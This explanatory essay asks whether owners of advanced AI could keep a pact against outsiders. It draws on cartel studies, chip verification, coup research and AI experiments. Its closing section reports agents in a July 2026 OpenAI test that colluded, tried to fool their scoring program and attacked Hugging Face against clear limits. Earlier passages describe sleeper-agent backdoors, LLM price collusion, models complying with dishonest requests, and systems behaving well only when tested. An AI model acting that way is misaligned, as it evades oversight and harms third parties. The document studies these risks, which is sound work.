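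This evidence is a limited guide to how long an agreement among AI owners would last. Researchers mostly study cartels that left records or that prosecutors caught, and cartels that stayed better hidden may have lasted longer. Nearly 80% of the 81 convicted cartels ended when competition authorities intervened. AI owners who controlled the most powerful governments would face no such authority, so their agreement might last longer than a cartel of vitamin makers.

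That difference is smaller than it looks, because companies often reported their own cartels once collusion had stopped paying. When the French company Rhône-Poulenc was in trouble over a vitamin cartel, it confessed to a separate cartel in methionine, an animal-feed ingredient. A growing competitor had already made the methionine cartel nearly useless. Rhône-Poulenc didn't mention its cartel in methylglucamine, a chemical for medical imaging, which was doing very well and whose two members controlled the entire world market.

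Outsiders could try to create a similar temptation by offering a reward to the first owner that broke the agreement. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, if such an offer raised the payoff from cheating once from 15 to 20, the discount factor needed to keep the agreement would rise from 0.45 to about 0.63. Outsiders would need something valuable to offer, and an owner that had helped to harm them would have to trust them to deliver it.

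Governments can also make collusion more durable. Forty Japanese export cartels with active state support lasted ten years on average, about twice as long as cartels in the other studies usually did. Levenstein and Suslow leave out state-run cartels, such as the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, because governments have aims besides profit and other ways to enforce agreements. The same would be true of a pact between American, Chinese and Russian owners, but its members, unlike the vitamin makers, would also be able to destroy one another.

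How long an agreement would need to last depends on what the owners wanted to do. If they slowly excluded outsiders, cutting outsiders' income by 2% a year, it would take 35 years to halve that income, about five times as long as the typical convicted cartel survived. Outsiders could hope for such a pact to break down, but perhaps not permanently, because cartels often form again. Potash producers colluded in at least eight separate periods from 1877 onwards. An agreement to kill outsiders might need to hold for only a few weeks. But during those weeks each owner's forces would be spread across the world, and a partner waiting for one good chance to win permanently would be most likely to take it.

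## Whether AI would make such an agreement easier to keep

Members of a cartel can't see everything their partners do, and they can't bind themselves to keep their word. Advanced AI might help with both problems. Owners could use it to inspect one another's data centres, or have the agreement carried out by programs that can't break it. Their AI systems might even start colluding without anyone proposing it. Owners who also held shares in one another's companies would have less to gain by cheating. If any of this worked well, the many cartels that collapsed would be a poor guide to what AI owners could do.

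### What inspectors could find

Each partner in a pact would want to know whether the others were secretly building better AI. People who design AI treaties face nearly the same problem, and most of their proposals start with counting computer chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the monitoring of AI chips into three tasks: watching the chips in declared data centres, following new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They think the first two are manageable. Inspectors can stay at a declared site and, in the worst case, cut off its power. New chips come from very few factories, and only three companies make the fast memory the chips need. Finding hidden data centres is much harder, especially when they are small.

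| Size of site, in H100 chips | What it looks like from above | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | A small building with a very large cooling plant | Yes, unless someone disguises it |
| 1,000 | A building with coolers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | Doubtful |
| 100 | A 12-metre container | No |

The limit of 10,000 chips rests on a single study that used public images, so intelligence agencies can probably do better. But a state could also try hard to hide its chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out concealed sites of up to 100,000. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers data centers on the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could train a leading model there.

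Sales records help narrow the search. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for, five times as many as xAI had in Memphis in 2025.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips instead of looking for suspicious buildings. They add that developers are getting better at training one model across many sites, which makes the size of any single site less important. Inspectors could counter this by limiting how fast data moves between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a slow outside connection could still be used to answer users' questions, but would be of little use in a large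 training run. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), includes such limits.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. They think each could eventually be enough by itself, but engineers have not yet built or properly tested much of the equipment. Scher and Thiergart also say that most methods need years of research, though physical inspections could begin immediately.

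Even imperfect inspections could make a pact much more stable. In the earlier example of two owners who keep chips from outsiders, if its partner would discover cheating after one year, an owner complies when it values next year's income at 45% (5/11) or more of this year's. If discovery takes three years, the figure rises to 77% (the cube root of 5/11), so many more owners would be tempted to cheat if inspections were slow.

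Inspections could also deter an owner from trying to defeat the others for good. With three equal owners and no extra penalty for failure, an owner gains on average from a surprise attack if it has more than a one-in-three chance of success. Suppose a secret AI system would give one owner a 60% chance. If inspectors have a 50% chance of finding the system in time for the others to stop the attack, the chance of success falls to 30%, and the owner does better by keeping the agreement.

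However, neither chip counts nor satellites would detect a better algorithm. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a cheat would have to hide. If that number halved every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 6,000 in four years, too few for satellites to find reliably.

Conspirators would also have trouble using whistleblowers and interviews, because engineers can't report violations of an agreement they don't know exists. The owners could get around this by signing a public safety treaty. Inspectors would then count the chips in good faith, and the owners would learn most of what they needed to know about one another.

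### Programs that read each other's code

Inspections only help an owner detect a partner's cheating, so a machine that could not cheat would be better. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this could work in theory in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player writes a program to play for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses.

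The payoffs below come from the experiments in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). The first number in each pair is owner A's payoff.

| | B cooperates | B betrays |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A betrays | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without programs, both owners betray and get 0. Now suppose both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise betrays. The programs match, so both cooperate and each owner gets 2. If B submits any other program, A's program betrays it, and B gets 0 at best. Neither owner can gain by switching, even though they play only once and can't punish a betrayal later. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the idea back to 1984.

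A rule that requires identical programs is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that cooperation would fail if one copy had a harmless extra comment in its code. American and Chinese engineers would probably struggle to agree on exactly the same code.

A more flexible program cooperates if it can find a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs will cooperate with each other if they are allowed to search for long enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. By the theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it is provable, both programs can find the proof and will cooperate, which makes it true. The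 formal system can prove this too, so the statement is provable, and both programs will find the proof and cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common. With eight kinds of program that could read each other completely, every population they tried ended up cooperating. When programs had only partial information about one another, more information generally led to more cooperation. But the researchers proved that if each player can change what its program does without the other noticing, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means that both players betray each other.

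Real owners would have serious difficulty checking each other's AI systems, because today's systems consist of billions of learned numbers that nobody can read the way a programmer reads code. Partners could test each other's systems, but Duclaux and colleagues note that a system able to recognise a test can behave well during it and differently afterwards.

The program binds only the machines it controls, not their owner. A president could submit a program that would keep the agreement and still have a second drone fleet that ran something else. To be safe from each other, owners would have to let the program control nearly all their weapons and give up the power to overrule it. People who had gone to great lengths to gain control of the world might not agree to that.

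### One machine for several owners

Rivals could go further and build a single AI together, then put it in charge of what they now control separately. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* compares this with building separate systems designed to avoid fighting each other. According to the essay, the joint system seems better for the world, but developers may have weak reasons to prefer separate ones.

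The joint system would serve a weighted mix of its owners' aims. Suppose it has two owners, A and B, and has to decide how to use the Moon. A's favourite plan is worth 10 to A and nothing to B, B's favourite is worth 10 to B and nothing to A, and a compromise is worth 7 to each. If the system gives A's aims a weight of *w* and B's a weight of 1 − *w*, it scores the three plans at 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 7. It chooses the compromise when *w* is between 0.3 and 0.7.

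This could solve the commitment problem. In the earlier example, the rising owner could have prevented a war by paying the declining one 60 a year, but couldn't bind itself to do so. A joint system that controlled both armies could keep dividing the income 60 to 40, however strong either side would otherwise have become.

But someone has to check that the system has the agreed weights. If A's engineers could secretly change *w* from 0.5 to 0.71, the system would give A the whole Moon, and B might not notice the change until that happened. B could test the finished system, but Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can hide a flaw that no practical test will find. Their proof doesn't cover a superintelligence, but there is little reason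 to expect one to be easier to check.

B would do better to watch the AI being built from start to finish. Both sides could supply engineers and guards, agree on the training data, and carry out every step at a site that neither controlled alone. Scher and Thiergart recommend that states start developing jointly trusted data centres early. Even so, the owner with the better AI would have a better chance of hiding something from the other. Owners might use other AI systems to do the checking, but these could also have hidden flaws, or side with the system they were supposed to check.

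Even if both owners built the system honestly, training could give it aims that neither wanted, and both would then lose everything. The owners would also have to hand over their forces at the same time, since whoever went first would be defenceless until the other followed. Afterwards they would no longer be owners in any practical sense, because they would receive only what the system gave them.

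A system like this would give no direct weight to outsiders' interests. Outsiders might still do fairly well if one owner cared about them, since the system would take that owner's wishes into account. But if none did, outsiders could no longer hope for a quarrel among the owners or a more generous successor.

### Pricing algorithms that never talk

Simple algorithms can raise prices together without any agreement. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), using a method called Q-learning. Each algorithm keeps a table of how profitable each price has been, depending on what both sellers charged in the previous round. It tries prices at random at first, then increasingly chooses the price with the best record in the table.

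Two of these algorithms sold competing products that cost 1 to make. Ordinary competition would have led to a price of about 1.47, and a single company owning both products would have charged about 1.93. The algorithms usually settled on prices between these and earned 70 to 90% of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut its own, much as a cartel member would to punish a cheat, and both then returned to the old price over several rounds.

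The algorithms needed about a million rounds to learn this, which would take 114 years at one price change an hour. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms can sometimes learn to collude much faster. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) says there is no evidence that real sellers widely use Q-learning.

Language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two copies of GPT-4 set prices in the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each model saw the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The two models could not communicate.

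Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, and small changes in the wording of the instructions had a large effect on how far. Instructions that simply stressed profit led to near-monopoly profits. Prices were lower, but still above the competitive level, when the instructions mentioned that lower prices usually increase sales. When the researchers took sentences about avoiding a price war from some runs and inserted them into the models' notes in others, prices went up. This is good evidence that the reasoning in the notes affected the prices. The main results held when Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

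Rival AI owners would probably use different systems, so it matters whether different models can collude. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had cheap models from four companies set prices in four-seller markets for 200 rounds at a time. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would make, compared with 72% for Google's Gemini and 24% for DeepSeek. OpenAI's GPT captured none, because its prices drifted too high and never settled. Mixing the models didn't reliably prevent collusion, although markets with one of each were less collusive than average. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep any market unstable. Claude and DeepSeek earned more than Gemini when they shared a market with it, because Gemini tended to set the highest prices and they charged slightly less.

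Other recent work casts doubt on the cartel interpretation. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment by Calvano and colleagues and got the same high prices. But the punishments deterred only price cuts that a sensible seller wouldn't have made anyway. The algorithms never tried the cuts that would have been profitable. When the researchers paired algorithms from separate runs and stopped them from learning further, coordination fell by 80%. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) shows that high prices can also last without any punishment.

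If the algorithms kept prices high because they had failed to find a profitable way to betray each other, better AI might make collusion less stable. An owner's AGI would presumably look for ways to betray the owner's partners, and find some that no human adviser had thought of.

Simulated markets also differ from world politics. A seller who loses one round can respond in the next, while a state that loses its nuclear weapons can't. No seller in these experiments could destroy another or grow strong enough to rule the market alone. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on whether AI systems would help states to plan a mass killing.

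They are better evidence about exclusion. If American and Chinese AI systems both advised their owners to keep chip prices high and avoid a price war, poor countries could lose access to AI without anyone intending it. Prosecutors would have trouble stopping this, since American law generally allows companies to coordinate prices if they never communicate about it, according to *Learning to Charge More*. Telling the systems not to collude might not stop it either. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, cited by Lee, such instructions failed to reduce collusion among language models, but outside enforcement worked.

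### Shareholders who own the competition

Owners might also compete less if the same investors held shares in all their companies. Suppose an airline could earn an extra $10 million by cutting its fares, and this would cost a rival $15 million. An investor with 5% of the first airline alone would gain $500,000, but one with 5% of both would lose $250,000 and would prefer that neither airline cut its fares.

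José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu looked for this effect in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018). They used American data from 2001 to 2014, when a few large fund managers owned big stakes in several competing airlines. Ticket prices rose on routes where the overlap in ownership increased. They estimated that fares were 3 to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. They found a similar pattern when BlackRock bought a rival fund manager in 2009, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to fares.

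In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone disputed the result. The original measure combines who owns the airlines with each airline's share of passengers on a route. Dennis and his co-authors found that the link with prices came from the passenger shares, and that ownership contributed little. This is a strong objection, since passenger shares and fares can change together for many reasons, such as a competitor leaving the route. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found in 2021 that American cereal prices are better explained by each company maximising its own profits than by each company considering its shareholders' other investments. The incentive makes sense in theory, but the evidence that managers act on it is weak.

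Shared ownership would probably matter even less in AI. Amazon, Google and Microsoft own parts of laboratories they compete with, but founders and a non-profit board hold most of the votes. American funds have no say in what DeepSeek does, and the Chinese and Russian governments have no shareholders. A company that owned 14% of its rival would lose less by coming second, which might make it a little less reckless in a race. But shares would be a poor guarantee of an agreement between owners who had become powerful enough to ignore the law.

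### The same tools in a treaty

Any tool that could help owners enforce a conspiracy could also help enforce a treaty that protects outsiders. A program that cooperates only with its own copy will enforce whatever agreement its designers write into it. Inspectors who can show that no owner is secretly building a stronger AI can also show outsiders that the owners are keeping a promise to share their AI. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* proposes a shared AI programme under international oversight, partly to remove the fear that might push states into a preventive war.

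Unlike a secret pact, a public treaty can reward whistleblowers, let many countries send inspectors, and publish what they find. Scher and Thiergart also suggest designing AI systems that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be extremely difficult for much more capable ones.

A treaty meant to make AI safe could exclude most of the world. Under Koopmanschap and Barten's plan, members would normally refuse to transfer advanced chips, or the machines that make them, to anyone outside the agreement. This rule makes sense as a way to stop reckless projects, but if only AI owners belonged to the agreement, it would also give them a legal and well-policed means of keeping AI from everyone else. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise power, and suggest requiring several parties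 to approve any enforcement action, but this would help outsiders only if some of them were among those parties.

Some outsiders could insist on a part in overseeing the agreement while the owners still need them. Any plan to track new chips requires the cooperation of TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments could make that cooperation conditional on a permanent place among the inspectors and a vote over who may receive chips.

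## How many people a conspiracy needs, and whether AI could replace them

Somebody has to carry out whatever the owners agree to do. Until now that has meant soldiers, officials and engineers, any of whom could refuse, warn the victims or change sides. Advanced AI could do their jobs and so remove many of these chances to stop a conspiracy, provided it obeyed its owners.

### Why so many people have had to go along

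In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a nationalist politician, Wolfgang Kapp, chancellor of Germany. Senior officials ignored his orders, the central bank refused him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up within a week, although nobody had defeated his soldiers.

Soldiers don't automatically follow a plotter either. For *Seizing Power*, Naunihal Singh studied 471 attempted coups between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants. He concludes that a coup is more like a coordination game, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are going to do, than a battle or an election. Plotters therefore succeed by making others believe that the coup will succeed, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

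A small calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an officer's payoff is 1 if he ends up on the winning side and −9 if he ends up on the losing side, because losers go to prison or die. If he thinks the coup has a chance *q* of succeeding, his expected payoff is q − 9(1 − q) from joining and (1 − q) − 9q from opposing. If he cares only about ending up on the winning side, he joins when *q* is more than 50%. If he dislikes the plotters so much that joining lowers his payoff by 2, he still joins when *q* is more than 60%.

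Plotters therefore often seize the radio station early and announce that they have already won, which Singh calls "making a fact", according to a review in Australian Outlook. Officers told Singh that they didn't want to waste their men on a lost cause or fire on fellow soldiers, which helps explain why coups rarely kill many people.

In August 1991 the top Soviet commanders supported a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, but it failed within three days, partly because special forces would not storm the Russian parliament building. Controlling the news isn't always enough either. In The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Beth Rabinowitz points out that Turkish plotters took over the state broadcaster in 2016 and still lost. She also mentions a 1967 attempt in Ghana that ended when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, and she thinks the officers' loyalty explains that failure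 better than the theory in Singh's book does.

People refuse terrible orders less often than one might hope. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army imprisoned him and sent the troops under another commander. In July 1942 the commander of a German police battalion in Poland told his men to shoot about 1,500 Jewish villagers, and offered to excuse anyone who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of the nearly 500 men accepted the offer at first. Human participants are a real obstacle to seizing power, because plotters need so many of them and can't be sure what they will do, but they are a much weaker obstacle to killing people who have already lost all power.

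### Who brings dictators down

A ruler also needs helpers after taking power. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Milan Svolik counted the ways authoritarian leaders lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths and constitutional departures. He could establish what happened in 303 cases.

| How the leader lost power | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by insiders | 205 | 68% |
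| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to become a democracy | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders here include ministers and party officials as well as generals. They ended more than two thirds of these leaders' careers, and a leader who could replace them all with obedient machines would remove that threat.

But insiders often remove a dictator because they want his job. Leonid Brezhnev helped depose Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and then ran the Soviet Union for 18 years. Outsiders would therefore lose less from the end of palace coups than one might infer from the 68%. They would still lose the restraint that the threat of a coup places on a dictator. Svolik argues that a dictator's allies can stop him from taking more power only by threatening to replace him, since no court will enforce their agreement with him.

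A few dictators escape this threat. Svolik describes how Joseph Stalin began as first among equals and took power from his colleagues step by step, until none of them could challenge him. This is rare because a dictator has to take several such steps, and each could provoke a rebellion. A leader with AI staff might need fewer steps. Davidson and colleagues warn that he could use AI to replace even the allies who helped him take power. That prospect should also make allies harder to recruit, because a general has little reason to join a coup if he expects a machine to take his job afterward.

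### How long a secret lasts

Every participant in a secret plan could also reveal it. David Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for this risk. If *N* people know a secret and each has a chance *p* of exposing it in any year, the chance *L* that it comes out within *t* years is

L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − p)^N)).

The term 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one conspirator talks in a given year. Grimes treats this as a constant yearly rate of exposure, and the rest of the formula converts it into the chance of exposure within *t* years.

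He estimated *p* from three American scandals: the mass surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least a 50% chance of coming out by the time it did. This gave values of *p* from 4.09 in a million for the surveillance to 245 in a million for the FBI. The table shows the results of applying both values to a five-year secret.

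| People who know | Chance of exposure at the lowest rate | At the highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 18% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 66% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 1.2% |

Five weeks later, Grimes published a *Correction* (2016) to the formula for groups whose size changes over time. Under the original formula, the chance that a secret had already leaked could fall as the conspirators died, which is impossible. The correction doesn't change his values of *p*, and it doesn't affect the results above, since they assume a constant number of people.

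The formula also makes very large conspiracies look too safe. It caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, so it gives even a million conspirators a 37% chance of keeping their secret for a year.

A more serious objection is that Grimes used only secrets that had come out. Hagen points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) that nobody can count undiscovered conspiracies, so nobody knows what fraction fail. If nine similar programmes had stayed hidden for each one exposed, the true rate might be roughly a tenth of Grimes's estimate. At a tenth of his lowest rate, the 18% for 10,000 people would fall to about 2%.

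Grimes acknowledged this possible bias but thought his other assumptions more than made up for it. He counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing about the surveillance. If only 1,000 knew, each was 30 times as likely to talk as his lowest rate implies. Overcounting would make his estimate of the leak rate too low, while the bias towards exposed secrets would make it too high, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger. The percentages are therefore unreliable as forecasts, but the formula is more useful for comparing groups of different sizes, because cutting the number of participants from 10,000 to 100 makes a leak far less likely at either rate.

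Hagen also doubts that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said publicly in 2006 that the phone company was helping the NSA collect data, but little changed until Snowden produced documents seven years later. The Tuskegee researchers published their results in medical journals for decades. Exposure can also come too late to stop a conspiracy, as it would if owners had already killed the outsiders they conspired against.

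From the 1970s, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme that violated a treaty it had signed. Western governments had suspicions, but they learned how large the programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989. Many of the staff believed they were doing ordinary medical or defensive work. A conspiracy of AI owners could divide its work in the same way, so that only a small share of the people working on it knew its purpose.

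An agreement among several owners would still be riskier than a plot by one. If 100 people in each of three countries knew the plan, the chance of a leak within five years at the highest leak rate would be about 30%, compared with 11% for 100 people in one country. A leak in any of the three countries would expose all three owners.

### Employees who might talk

Employees of AI companies are the people best placed to expose such a plan today. They would see unusual training runs and strange orders first, and they can put some pressure on their employers as well as talk to journalists. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse military drone footage, and Google did not renew the contract. But in 2025 the company dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons.

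Employees may also use their power to protect their leader. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless it brought him back. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The employees showed that they could overrule the people legally in charge of the company, but the public can't count on them to use that power for its benefit.

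Companies can penalise employees for speaking up. Until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees that they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. It withdrew the threat after journalists reported it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars the largest AI developers from punishing safety staff who report a serious danger to the public. The law would probably protect an engineer who found plans for a biological attack, but it might not protect one who found that the next model would secretly obey the chief executive. No such law would help an engineer whose own government was part of the conspiracy.

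Employees can do all this only while they work at the company. If AI systems took over most of the research, a company could dismiss the people most likely to object, or not replace them when they leave.

### Three ways to need fewer people

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways advanced AI could help a small group seize power. In each, the AI replaces different people, as this table shows.

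| Development | People it could replace | What those people could otherwise do |
|---|---|---|
| AI staff loyal to one leader | Soldiers, police, officials, company employees | Refuse orders, go on strike, join a rival |
| Hidden loyalties in AI that others use | Accomplices inside armies and governments | Back out or confess |
| Exclusive access to the best AI | Weapons designers, hackers, planners, lawyers | Refuse to help, or warn the public |

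In Singh's coordination game, a human officer watches what others are doing because he is afraid of ending up on the losing side. Loyal AI staff would change that calculation. Whether a robot was instructed to obey the president or to obey the law and refuse to join his coup, it could keep following its instructions no matter which side was winning, so whoever wrote them would have decided the outcome long before the coup began.

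Davidson and colleagues expect officials to want military AI to follow the law, so they don't expect it to obey one person by default. But they worry that nobody will settle what it should do when the president's orders conflict with the law. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival buys robot soldiers in a hurry and trains them to follow both the law and the president. The robots then obey some of the president's illegal orders.

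Copies of one AI system would also tend to make the same choice. If a plot involves 1,000 people and each has a 1% chance of warning the authorities, a warning is almost certain. If it involves 1,000 copies of one system that all behave alike, the chance of a warning is about 1%. Davidson and colleagues therefore want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers, and to make sure no one person can direct enough of it to carry out a coup.

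Buying military robots from several suppliers would give only limited protection against a coup. Suppose there are four suppliers, and each one's robots independently have an 80% chance of obeying an illegal order. Plotters who need all four have a 41% chance of getting them. But they may not need all four. Davidson and colleagues note that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when other forces stayed out of it. To stop the plotters, the remaining robots would have to fight them, and robots trained to refuse illegal orders may not have been trained to do that.

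Hidden loyalties in AI would let a leader use other people's machines. Davidson and colleagues imagine a chief executive who has replaced his engineers with obedient AI. He tells it to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, including the ones that run military robots. The generals who buy the robots don't know about the plot, so they can't expose it, and the number of conspirators (*N* in Grimes's formula) could fall to one.

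*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, demonstrated a simple version of this by training models to write safe computer code when the instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, four teams examined a model without knowing what hidden aim its trainers had given it. Three teams found the aim. The fourth, which failed, was the only one that could not inspect the model's internal workings or its training data.

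That result supports the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose against hidden loyalties. They want independent auditors to examine models, training data and training code, and they want security measures that even senior executives can't get around. An auditor who can only question a finished model may well miss a hidden loyalty.

A secret loyalty would have drawbacks for the plotter too. It would have to survive years of retraining, by people and machines, that wasn't designed to preserve it, and he could hardly test it in realistic conditions without giving himself away. The trigger in *Sleeper Agents* was a date, which is much easier to recognise than the right moment for a coup. If hidden loyalties were impossible to detect, he also couldn't be sure that a rival or one of his own engineers hadn't planted a different one.

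A leader with exclusive access to advanced AI would not need human experts. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a top specialist, if such systems exist by then and run as efficiently as a human brain. The leader could use them to design weapons, plan a coup and look for loopholes in the constitution without asking anyone who might object.

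They propose that developers share advanced systems with several independent groups and tell outsiders what the systems can do. They would avoid a single national AI project unless it is needed to reduce other dangers. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner instead favours a government project because he trusts the military chain of command, courts and Congress more than the head of a private company. Sharing systems also gives more people a chance to steal or misuse them.

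Aschenbrenner is right that a company's chief executive faces fewer legal restraints than a president. But most of the restraints on a president work through people who can refuse, and a president with exclusive access to such AI would need fewer of those people. Sharing the AI with Congress, the courts and a few competing companies would preserve some restraint without giving everybody access. If the owners had made a pact, however, sharing the AI among themselves would not restrain them, so some of the groups with access would have to be outsiders.

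Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards before seizing power. They also wrote the safeguards for democracies. China and Russia have no independent legislature that could oversee an AI project and no courts that could stop one, so the safeguards would restrain at most one of the three owners.

### Whether AI would refuse to help

If AI replaced the people who could refuse to take part, the AI itself might refuse. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic writes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and that it wants Claude's refusal to serve as a similar check. The constitution forbids Claude to help anyone kill or disempower most of humanity, or seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

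OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has said since 2025 that the company will not allow people to use its models for genocide, mass surveillance or "targeted or scaled exclusion". The last of these closely resembles what a pact between AI owners might aim for.

Both companies are much more cautious about letting their models report wrongdoing. Anthropic tells Claude to more or less rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without permission, because it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement. OpenAI doesn't want its models to make whistleblowing a goal of their own. This is sensible while models often misunderstand what they see, since a false accusation could ruin someone. But AIs that replaced human staff and followed these rules perfectly would refuse to join a conspiracy and then not report it, so the plotter could try again with a different model.

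Someone who runs an AI company might easily find a model with fewer restrictions. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general models and that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Developers also keep versions with fewer restrictions for research. OpenAI gave outside investigators one such version of GPT-5.6 Sol this summer. The rules therefore restrain customers much more than they restrain the people who run the companies, who can change the rules or train a model without them.

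Slow exclusion might not break the rules. Anthropic asks Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by looking at how someone gained it, whether they remain accountable, and whether they act openly. Owners who bought up farmland at market prices, or persuaded a legislature to cut welfare payments by 2% a year, could pass the tests of how they gained power and whether they act openly. A plotter could also divide an obviously criminal plan into tasks that look innocent, as the managers of the Soviet weapons programme did with their human staff.

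There is only indirect evidence on whether models would refuse to help a conspiracy in practice. Nils Köbis and colleagues (2025) asked people and language models to cheat for somebody else's profit, for instance by misreporting dice rolls. Most people refused when the instructions were plainly dishonest, but most of the models complied. Explicit prohibitions made the models more honest, but not reliably so. By contrast, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the model sometimes wrote to journalists or the police if it had evidence of serious fraud and instructions to take the initiative.

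Neither test was much like a real coup. The dice game had low stakes, and a model that recognises an invented coup as a test may behave better than it would in a real one. Still, the results give little reason to hope that today's models are more principled than the clerks and soldiers they might replace.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

A conspirator would have the opposite worry, that his AI might not obey him. In July 2026 OpenAI lost control of a large number of its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR, which studies the abilities and risks of AI systems, sent investigators.

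On 8 July OpenAI started a test of hacking ability with tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

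OpenAI hadn't asked for any of this. Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for a way to fool the scoring program. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. Their instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment.

Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. METR found that the agents expected the attack to help the group and were generally inclined to help one another. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn from the result. The *Brief independent investigation* quotes an agent that refused to take part because the attack was malicious, but such refusals were rare.

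The agents ignored clear limits, organised themselves and worked for days towards an aim that their owner didn't share, which should alarm any owner who planned to rely on obedient AI. Outsiders have little reason to be pleased either, because the agents harmed a company that had nothing to do with their task and weren't disobeying to protect anyone. Nearly all of them went along once others had started. AI systems would need independent judgement to replace the people who would refuse to take part in a conspiracy, and these agents showed very little of it.

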